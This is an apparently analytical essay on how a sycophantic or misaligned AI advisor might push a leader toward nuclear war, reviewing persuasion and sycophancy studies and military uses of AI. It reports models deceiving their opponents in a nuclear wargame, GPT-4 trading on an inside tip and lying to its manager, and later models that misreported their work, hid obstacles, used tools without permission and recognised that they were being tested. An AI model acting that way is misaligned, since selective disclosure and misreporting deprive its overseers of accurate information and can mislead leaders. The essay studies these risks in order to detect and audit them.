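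Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a right answer, it reduced their errors and made them more certain. They also suggest that the 38% of points against a person's leaning may have influenced people more than the 62% in favour, because people had usually already thought of the reasons for their own side. People may also discount a chatbot's praise, as they discount an advertisement's.

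With the extra instruction, 77% of the points favoured the participant's leaning, and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving people's choices about the same as if they had not talked to a chatbot. Across the tasks, the more one-sided the chatbot was, the less it moderated people. If that trend continued linearly, a chatbot that raised only supporting points would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still a modest effect. This extrapolation is rough because neither chatbot was that one-sided on average.

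The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain than the ordinary one did, while reducing their errors by less, though not always by a statistically significant margin. This is closer to what Heuer described. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, a difference too small to suggest that many of them noticed the sycophancy. Knowing about the danger did not help either, as the ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on people who named flattery as a major problem with AI as on those who did not.

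None of the thirty decisions involved an enemy. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved, and cite a 2025 study of personal quarrels by Cheng and colleagues. People who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic AI became more convinced they were right, and less willing to make peace, than people who discussed one with an AI designed to be the opposite. A quarrel resembles a rivalry between states more than a choice of coffee does. But the study did not compare the sycophantic AI with having no AI, so it cannot show that the conversation made things worse than leaving people alone.

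### Why both results can be right

Batista and Griffiths compared agreeable evidence with unbiased evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreeable advice with no advice. The difference matters because somewhat slanted advice can be worse than fair advice but still better than none.

The chatbots also differed in what they supplied. In the puzzle, every new sequence was a new fact, and participants had no other way to learn about the rule. In the thirty decisions, the chatbot mostly offered considerations, which people could weigh against what they already knew about money, risk or fairness. Repeating an argument makes it less persuasive, but each new report about bombers can add to the evidence.

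A leader who relies on an AI's briefings to estimate the chance of an attack would be in the position of the puzzle solvers, because nobody can work out from common sense where a rival's submarines are. Deciding whether to strike first is more like the thirty decisions, since the leader has to weigh consequences that any adult can imagine. An ordinary sycophantic AI would probably mention retaliation now and then, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this could pull a frightened leader back. A misaligned advisor that wanted a war would not mention retaliation. The thirty decisions are therefore the better guide to a sycophantic AI, but the puzzle is the better guide to a misaligned one, although it is a much more limited experiment.

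Neither experiment covers the leader's other sources. The puzzle solvers had only the chatbot, while a leader has a defence minister and a telephone.

### Advisors that change people's minds

Magruder's principle implies that an advisor should find it harder to contradict a belief than to confirm it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested something close to this with 81 people who read short descriptions of medical symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recorded voice present an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's first choice and half did not.

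When the AI disagreed, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. When it agreed, they changed it 1.2% of the time and became more confident. An AI advisor can therefore change people's beliefs quite often, at least when they formed those beliefs a few seconds earlier and have no expertise. The small sample consisted mostly of the researchers' acquaintances, plus sixteen people they recruited at an event. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment shows how much the AI influenced people but not whether they were right to change their minds.

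AI advice can confirm experts' mistakes too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own wrong one, the pathologist held to the error more firmly. Time pressure weakened this effect, which is mildly reassuring for decisions made in a crisis. But in another study that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, people with 25 seconds to decide rejected wrong AI advice more often than people with ten, so time pressure does not protect people in general.

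*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change minds. In the first of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a government policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

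The debaters moved people 8.3 points further toward the policy than an unrelated chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters, or about 13 points in all. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to a person. The AI's lead over the humans was also larger among people who initially disagreed than among those who agreed, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agree have less room to move.

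An AI advisor might therefore depend less on the leader's existing fears than a wartime deceiver did. But participants who knew more about a subject were harder for the AI to win over. Its lead over the humans was 5.4 points with them, compared with 7.0 with less knowledgeable participants, and national leaders have usually thought about their main rival for years.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write them. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by about four points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI writing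 the few-page briefing described in the first section could therefore lose much of this advantage, but could regain it whenever the leader asks a long series of follow-up questions.

A 13-point shift in agreement with a policy also doesn't mean a 13-point shift in the estimated chance of an attack, and agreeing is much easier than acting. Hackenburg and colleagues did test action, and found that their AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

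Advisors may have less effect than persuaders. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers recruited 450 people to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and another 150 to act as advisors. The deciders discussed the choice with ChatGPT, a human advisor or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. One likely reason for the contrast is that Hackenburg's AI was trying to raise money, whereas these participants were discussing what to do with their own. If so, an advisor's aim matters more than whether people like talking to it.

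### Officers in training

Military staff would stand between an AI advisor and any launch, so it matters whether training makes people harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

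Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything they needed to check the advice. The experiment tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence gives reason to question it.

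The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are out of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. They estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

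Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but there are others. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, about what guessing between two answers would give. Many members of the public may have had no firm opinion for the AI to overturn. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, but not necessarily all.

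Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and take this as a sign of distrust. This figure is hard to interpret. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those where the participant's first answer already matched the AI's. A participant who agreed with the AI from the start had no reason to switch, but would apparently still be counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues also say that their measure cannot separate distrust from ordinary confidence in one's first answer.

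The cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% for a source described as still in testing. Trusting a well-tested advisor more is sensible in general, but it would help a misaligned advisor that had passed its tests. A good record would help it too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

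The experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues note that it could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. If an advisor leaves out the photograph of bombers returning to base, the leader's mistake is closer to an error of omission, because the leader fails to ask about something the advisor never showed. So the cadets' advantage may give no protection at all against selective disclosure.

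Serving officers under real pressure have sometimes rejected a machine's output instead of trusting it. Kahn and colleagues mention the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and decided that it was hostile. This is a single case, and other people have had to reconstruct the crew's thinking. But it suggests that a frightened crew may accept a machine's output more readily when it confirms their fear than when it should calm them. The aircraft task could not show this because its participants had nothing to be afraid of.

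### Advisors with a hidden goal

An experiment on a misaligned advisor needs an AI with an aim hidden from the participants, and a few designs now include one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives an AI assistant a hidden incentive and instructs it to use manipulative tactics. After the conversation, participants rate the assistant's advice, say how far they would rely on it, and write down what they think the assistant was trying to achieve. They are then told about the incentive, give the same ratings again, and say whether their opinions have changed.

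This design adapts the suicide-note experiment to an AI advisor. The question about participants' opinions matters most, because people could easily stop trusting an advisor and still keep the view it gave them. Asking participants to guess the advisor's aim before revealing it also helps separate the two main questions of this subject, whether people follow the advice and whether they see through it, since a participant might do both.

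*AI Watchdog* (2026) sets out an experiment in which researchers script some of a chatbot's messages to manipulate the user. They record how many of these messages participants flag as suspicious, and whether participants still go along with the decision the chatbot is steering them toward. Some participants also see alerts from a separate program that looks for manipulation. But messages that use recognisable tricks are easier to flag than a briefing made up entirely of true reports.

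A leader would usually have a second source, and Liu and Sinchaisri designed an experiment to go with their model of competing advisors. Participants make a series of decisions with advice from a company's AI and sometimes from a personal AI too. In part of the experiment, the company's AI can adjust its recommendation to offset the personal AI's, and participants do not know this. In another part, they get the second opinion only if they type a code of four to ten characters within a few seconds. This is a reasonable imitation of a busy person deciding whether to phone someone else. But all participants go through the stages in the same order, so the effects of practice or boredom could be mistaken for an effect of the longer codes.

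An assigned goal is still different from a misaligned one, because the researchers choose the goal and usually the tactics. These experiments can show how people respond to an advisor that steers them, but not whether an AI would choose to steer people or how it would do so.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested a misleading AI on a serving head of government or cabinet minister. Leaders could be harder or easier to mislead than online participants. They have spent their careers among people who want something from them, which may make them suspicious, but they are also used to having their questions answered and their opinions praised. The cadets are probably the closest group, but they are in their early twenties and have never commanded a war.

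The contact in these experiments is also short. A conversation lasted a few minutes, and the participants who spent longest with an AI spent about an hour on the whole study. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the AI's influence grew or shrank over ten tasks, but ten tasks in an hour cannot show what three months of daily briefings would do. The leader might come to rely on the advisor completely, or might catch it in a mistake or get bored with it.

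The participants in these studies also had no staff who might disagree with the chatbot or whose careers depended on the leader's opinion. The cases from inside government suggest that this could matter a great deal, because the doubters around Johnson mostly kept quiet. Experiments on people using a chatbot alone cannot show whether an AI's confidence would silence such doubters or give them something to argue against.

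The stakes of war are the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. Participants could lose at most a share of £97 or a small bonus, and they had no reason to hesitate because they did not fear retaliation. The experiments could therefore overestimate how easily an advisor could push a leader into war. They may also underestimate how readily a frightened person accepts bad news, since no participant was frightened.

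Researchers could run a more realistic experiment than they have so far by recruiting retired officials and officers for a simulated crisis lasting several days. Some teams would get an impartial AI, and others one that shows only reports that are true but alarming. The researchers could count how many teams order a strike and how many ask to see what the AI left out.

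## What AI models do in tests, and how leaders and commanders use them

In the experiments on people, researchers usually told the chatbot how to behave. An AI that steered a leader toward war would have to act without such instructions. It would need to work out what the leader believes, build trust and mislead the people it works for. It would also need to be in a position to influence what the leader sees. Tests of models give some evidence on the first three abilities, and the way politicians and armed forces already use AI gives some evidence on whether it would be in that position.

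### Models as enemy leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in charge of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

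At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and a model threatened strategic strikes in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, quotes Claude's private reasoning from one such turn. Claude expected its opponent to count on continued restraint, and wrote that its "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Hitler's generals hid the 1941 attack from Stalin in much the same way, by letting him keep believing something comforting.

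GPT-5.2 did something similar in a game against Gemini, though perhaps not on purpose. It held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 did less than it said it would, and forecast a conventional mobilisation. In another game, Gemini wrote that the "crying wolf" might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Heuer described the same habit in human analysts.

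### What the rules of the game rewarded

Three of the 21 games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an alert, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with something one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the replacement but did not learn that it was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

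Payne wanted the accident rule to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Real mishaps can also make an action weaker, as when an order never arrives or an officer refuses to carry it out, but accidents in this game only ever made it stronger. They were also common, occurring in 86% of Payne's games. With a 10% chance of an accident on each nuclear-level move, a game with ten such moves would have at least one about 65% of the time. Each accident may also have provoked an opponent who took it for a deliberate choice.

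Payne says in the main discussion that GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, although three of his footnotes say it did. His count of how often each model crossed each nuclear threshold includes the two accidental wars, so the 95% may also include some tactical strikes that no model chose. But the rule cannot explain most of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

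The scoring may matter more than the accidents. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A model trying to win therefore had a good reason to escalate. Human players might have done the same, but Payne did not test any. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their behavior.

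The setup also invited deception by asking for an announcement and then, separately, for an action. The briefing for one leader described him as unpredictable and cunning, so a model that wrote about exploiting its unpredictable reputation was partly following its briefing. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a fair reply about the differences between the models, but it does not show that any of them would have deceived anyone under other rules.

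### From enemy leader to advisor

In Payne's game, the models lied to serve the states they were supposed to lead, and their targets knew they were facing an adversary. The models were in the position of Magruder, a general whose job included misleading the enemy. A misaligned advisor would be in the position of Pinkerton, who reported to his own side. The game cannot show whether a model would use the same skills against its own side, but it does show that models can track what others expect and act on it. One of the models was also honest in small matters and misleading in large ones. A misaligned advisor that was accurate except on a few important matters would follow the same pattern.

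The forecasts are the part of the game closest to an advisor's work, because a leader would ask an advisor what the rival will do. On Payne's ladder, where all-out war is 1,000 points, GPT-5.2 on average expected its opponents to act 43 points less aggressively than they did. Gemini expected them to act 55 points more aggressively than they did, and Claude 6 points more. Even with no motive to mislead, GPT-5.2 would have tended to reassure a leader and Gemini to alarm one. These errors might not carry over to forecasts about people, since every opponent was a model and the three did not face identical opponents.

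Deadlines changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain some of the change. Still, a government that tested an advisor only on questions without time pressure might learn little about the advice it would give a leader with an hour to decide.

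### Misleading the people they work for

A 2023 experiment came closer to the advisor's position. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm. The model received messages about the firm's poor results, then an inside tip that it knew it should not use. In many runs it traded on the tip and gave its manager a different reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to lie. But the lie covered up something the model had already done, and a cover-up is easier to explain than a plan to change what the manager believes about the world.

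Newer models have had similar problems in ordinary work. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI (2026) had called the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broad release so far. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the new model used outside tools and services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to the user.

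These accounts do not say how often the model misreported or what it misreported. OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to train better behaviour into later versions built on the same base model. It has since released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

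When the model leaves out known obstacles, it is selectively disclosing information to the people it works for. An intelligence summary that left out the bombers returning to base would have the same kind of gap. The model's likely motive is different, though, because hiding obstacles makes its own work look better, and training that rewards apparent success could produce this habit without giving the model any view about war. The tests support the idea that a current model might mislead its user by omission, but they don't show a model choosing its omissions to shift the user's beliefs over weeks toward an outcome it wants.

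The results could also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test might report more honestly during it.

### Agreement as a habit

Sycophancy is much better documented than steering. Cheng and colleagues, who studied personal quarrels in 2025, also tested eleven models on requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also mostly took the user's side. Newer models may do better or worse.

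How much a model flatters can change quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A private briefing system could become flattering in the same way if its supplier trained it on which briefings the leader liked. OpenAI learned of its mistake partly because many users complained, but a system with one important user would have nobody else to notice the flattery.

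Measurements of sycophancy are evidence that an AI would strengthen fears a leader brought to it, but not that it would create them.

### Users drawn into false beliefs

Some people have come to believe plainly false things during long conversations with chatbots. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens.*, describe the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who asked ChatGPT a casual question about pi. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous uses. He asked it more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

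Brooks was suspicious and repeatedly asked the right question, but he asked the source he should have doubted. After 50 such questions had failed, one independent opinion corrected him. Both points matter for a leader, but Brooks came to believe something new and flattering, so his case is poor evidence about old fears. A leader who can phone a defence minister would also find it hard to rely on a single source for three weeks.

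In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that it had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. A month earlier OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be roughly 560,000 people.

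Neither figure shows that chatbots caused the illness. Among 800 million people, many will have a psychotic or manic episode in any given period, whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Someone becoming ill may also stay up all night typing because of the illness. The newspaper found its own cases and had no comparison group, and OpenAI used software to look for signs in messages, without diagnosing anyone. The transcripts are better evidence than the counts because they show the chatbot's replies strengthening the belief at each step, as in the simulated conversations of Chandra and colleagues. Chatbots probably made some of these people worse, but nobody knows how many would have been well without them.

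### Leaders and officers who consult AI

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said that no sensitive information went into the chatbots. Asking for the opposite view is sensible, although a sycophantic model may make a weak case for it once the conversation reveals which side the user is on.

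In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". *Business Insider* reported the remark and said he was using a chatbot to help with decisions affecting his soldiers. He was talking about command and readiness, and there is no sign that he asked it about launching an attack. But South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, and the remark suggests that a senior officer there was not embarrassed to consult a chatbot.

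General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, has been more careful. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with the AI subordinate to human authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes this as an example of the public commitments he would like other nuclear powers to make. The commitment covers who decides, but not what AI may do to the information that person receives.

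Leaders also see AI output they didn't ask for. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that leaders in two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Pakistan, have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. No advisor was involved, but television and social media, which might otherwise contradict a slanted briefing, can also spread AI-generated falsehoods.

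### In wars and near nuclear command

Armed forces have used software to support decisions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes what the newer systems do. Some pick out tanks or aircraft in live video. Others combine many sources. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, brings together satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Users can set rules for when it alerts them and question it in ordinary language. Suppliers also advertise language models that draft reports and briefings.

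Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it, and that much about military systems is secret. They also argue that a criticism of one kind of AI may not apply to another. A program that finds tanks in video can make mistakes, but it has no information about what a head of government fears. A language model that drafts briefings and answers officials' follow-up questions is a far better candidate for the kind of advisor described in the first section.

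Militaries have put most of their AI effort into tracking and targeting, as the 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and sort them into thousands of strikes. The Americans hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to track tankers and helicopters. Nothing so far links AI to the decision to go to war. Axios reported in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that the US military also used Claude in the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Elon Musk's xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems.

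There is much less to report on nuclear command itself. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal decision procedures. But he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter the surrounding systems. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them.

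The people between a warning system and a leader can matter a great deal. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that it was wrong and reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the worry that an AI warning system might lead a government to remove such officers, or make them too trusting to do what Petrov did. It also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. Militaries want systems that work and test them hard, and leaders don't like to limit their own options. Since 2022 the United States has promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

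The same article argues that a state confident that it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, while a less confident state has more. If this is right, the governments most tempted to depend on AI for nuclear warning will tend to be those whose leaders already fear a first strike, and these are the leaders a deceiver relying on existing fears would want to target.

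### The leader who never asked

One objection to studies such as Payne's, made in AI Frontiers, is that an AI could start a nuclear war only if a leader consulted it while weighing a strike or had handed over the decision in advance. Neither is likely, because politicians have great confidence in their own judgement, and one who handed nuclear decisions to a machine would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

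The objection is strong against an AI that makes decisions and fairly strong against one whose advice a leader obeys. It is weaker against an AI that a leader only consults, since Kristersson and Taylor both volunteered that they consult AI, though on smaller matters. Payne conceded to Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that the models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

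Shanahan gives the best answer: an AI can influence a leader who never consults one. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise two hundred reports, and a colleague builds the summary into an assessment. A third official cuts the assessment to a paragraph in a paper on military options, and a general presents the paper to the president. The president has talked only to people, and they may not know that the model left out the reassuring reports. Shanahan thinks that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the analysis, so he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

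This route also makes it harder for a model to steer the president. The model receives the analyst's request but rarely any information about what the president thought of the result. Any official along the way may cut an item the model promoted or remember a report it left out. Even without information about its final reader or that reader's fears, a model could slant everything toward alarm, but the analysts would see the slanted version first and could check it against the original reports.

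### How much an AI could control today

What governments have made public suggests a patchy picture, and secret programmes might change it.

| Route to the leader | What AI does there now | Room to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, radar and intercepts | Finds and sorts objects and messages | Missed or mislabelled items, with no view of the leader |
| Analysts' reports and briefing papers | Summarises and drafts, to an extent that few readers can see | Choice of items and wording |
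| The leader's own chatbot | Answers questions and sees the leader's reactions | Full control of the answer, but little secret material |
| Formal nuclear warning | Older automation, with no known use of language models | Little |
| Ministers, allies and television | Helps to write what they read or show | Repetition of the same slant |

No known system controls most of these routes. The greatest danger at present is probably that one model, or several models with the same habits, influences two or three of them at once. In the earlier worked example, two impartial reports a round were enough to make a slanted summary harmless. Suppose that a minister's paper repeats the summary's main item because the same AI drafted both, and the leader counts it as separate confirmation. The summary and the paper together then add 0.227 to the leader's log-odds of an attack each round, while the two impartial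 reports subtract only 0.162. The leader would go from 20% to 90% certain of an attack in about 55 rounds, even though half of the items received each round are independent.

Using different models for different routes would help if the models don't share a bias. Payne's results give some hope of this, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini erred in opposite directions when they forecast the same kind of crisis. Ministers who grew up reading newspapers and have their own contacts abroad also help, and most leaders still have several.

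The advisor in the first section selected material from secret intelligence and saw the leader's reaction every day. Present systems seem to keep these two advantages apart. The software that reads intelligence today mostly serves analysts, while the chatbots that leaders consult personally receive the leader's questions but should not have the secret material. It would be convenient for a government to give its leader one assistant for both purposes, but that assistant would have both advantages.

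## Whether selective advice can be detected

Wartime targets were very bad at telling planted documents from real ones. Heuer reports that Whaley found ten cases in which one side got hold of the other's detailed plans before an attack. The targets believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and dismissed as fakes four of the five that were genuine leaks. They were right in one case out of ten, and coin tosses would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

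The count probably makes targets look worse at judging plans than they were, because Whaley's search favoured battles that ended in surprise, and targets who judged a plan correctly were less likely to be surprised.

A plausible explanation for the mistakes is that a deceiver writes a false plan to match what the target expects, while the real plan often doesn't match because its commander chose it to be surprising. Anyone who judges a document by how well it fits their expectations will tend to accept the fake and reject the real one. A leader who trusts a briefing because it sounds right is judging it the same way.

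### Why alertness can make things worse

Heuer doubted that being more suspicious would help analysts much in detecting deception. A magician's audience knows that a trick is coming, and the magician uses its alertness to control where it looks. An analyst who becomes sceptical of all the evidence has to rely more on prior beliefs, which may be wrong. If the deceiver is reinforcing those beliefs, the analyst will probably dismiss accurate reports, because they don't fit the beliefs and so look like tricks.

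The worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at 60% and receives ten reports, six alarming and four reassuring. Counting all ten raises the estimate to 77%. If the leader throws out two of the reassuring reports because of a warning about enemy deception, the estimate rises to 88% instead, past the 80% at which the leader in the first section would strike.

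Another proposal came from the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In each case, analysts discounted specific signs of an attack because they were already convinced that none would come. He concluded that governments should give such signs more weight. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases where analysts had rightly ignored alarming signs, and that his advice would produce more false alarms. The advice, which was meant to correct complacency, would also be dangerous for a leader who fears a first strike, because such a leader already gives alarming signs plenty of weight.

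### Rival explanations and missing evidence

Heuer preferred to change how analysts handle evidence, by having them list several explanations for what they see, including some that involve deception, and ask how likely each report would be under each one. A photograph of bombers dispersing could mean that a rival is preparing to attack, fears an attack, or is holding an exercise. If the photograph is equally likely in all three cases, it should not change anyone's mind about which is true. People tend to check only whether a report fits the explanation they already favour, and they are poor at thinking of alternatives. A government with an AI advisor would also need to list the possibility that the advisor is choosing alarming reports.

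Analysts should also ask what evidence is missing. Heuer suggests working out what an enemy plan would make visible, how likely anyone would be to see it, and what follows if nobody has. Suppose there is a 70% chance of seeing the rival's submarines leave port if an attack is coming, and a 10% chance otherwise. Not seeing them is then a third as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't, which lowers a 50% estimate of the chance of attack to 25%. An advisor that selects the news can leave out the fact that nobody saw submarines leaving, so somebody has to ask about it.

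Selective advice can also be hard to detect because it arrives a little at a time. American analysts later said that before the 1973 war they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not reviewed the evidence as a whole. A daily briefing encourages the same habit. Someone who reads thirty briefings in one afternoon may notice a pattern that the leader, reading one each morning, has missed.

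For large questions, Heuer recommended a dedicated counterdeception staff to work out whether somebody was deceiving the government. He thought it too much to expect one analyst to make the strongest case both for deception and against it. But he did not want the staff to become an elite, or a permanent devil's advocate that everybody could learn to ignore. He had no evidence that such a staff would work, only an analogy with the counterintelligence staffs that check human sources, and he expected modest gains at best.

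### What an AI advisor leaves behind

Heuer's staff would have been trying to work out a hostile government's plans from whatever it let slip. Even a large deception leaked little information. Whaley estimated that the D-Day deception employed perhaps 2,000 people, only a few dozen of whom were leaders or planners. He thought a deception was fairly easy to keep secret because so few people needed to know about it.

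An AI advisor would not need accomplices who might talk, but it would run on the target's own computers, where it could leave much better evidence than an enemy headquarters did. If the government kept every report the system received and every briefing and answer it produced, an auditor could find in a day the kind of omission that took decades to come to light in the NSA's Tonkin files.

Someone has to start keeping these records before there is any reason for suspicion. Leaders may object, because a log of their private questions would show what they are afraid of, which would also make it valuable to a rival's spies. A government might therefore be tempted to delete the records that an audit would need.

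The government could also have an auditor give a copy of the advisor the same morning's reports twice, changing only whether the leader's message says an attack seems likely or unlikely. An impartial advisor should choose much the same items both times, apart from chance variation, while a flattering one's choices will change with the leader's stated view.

In the worked example, two reports arrive each round, and about 48% of rounds bring one alarming and one reassuring report. Only these mixed rounds are useful for a rerun, because in the others the advisor has no choice. A consistent flatterer will follow the leader's mood in both runs of a mixed round, while an advisor that chooses at random will do so a quarter of the time. Each mixed round in which the choices follow the leader's mood therefore multiplies the odds of flattery over random choice by four. An auditor who starts at even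 odds would reach 100 to 1 after about seven rounds, including the unmixed ones. If the government has kept its records, the auditor can rerun old rounds in one sitting.

Simulations by Chandra and colleagues give some indirect support for this. Their informed users learned, on average, roughly how sycophantic the chatbot was, because its replies varied with what they said. A rerun creates the same variation on purpose. But the simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its replies. A real auditor would have to make several runs to average out chance, use the same version of the software and restore the earlier conversation, since the advisor may be responding to something the leader said before.

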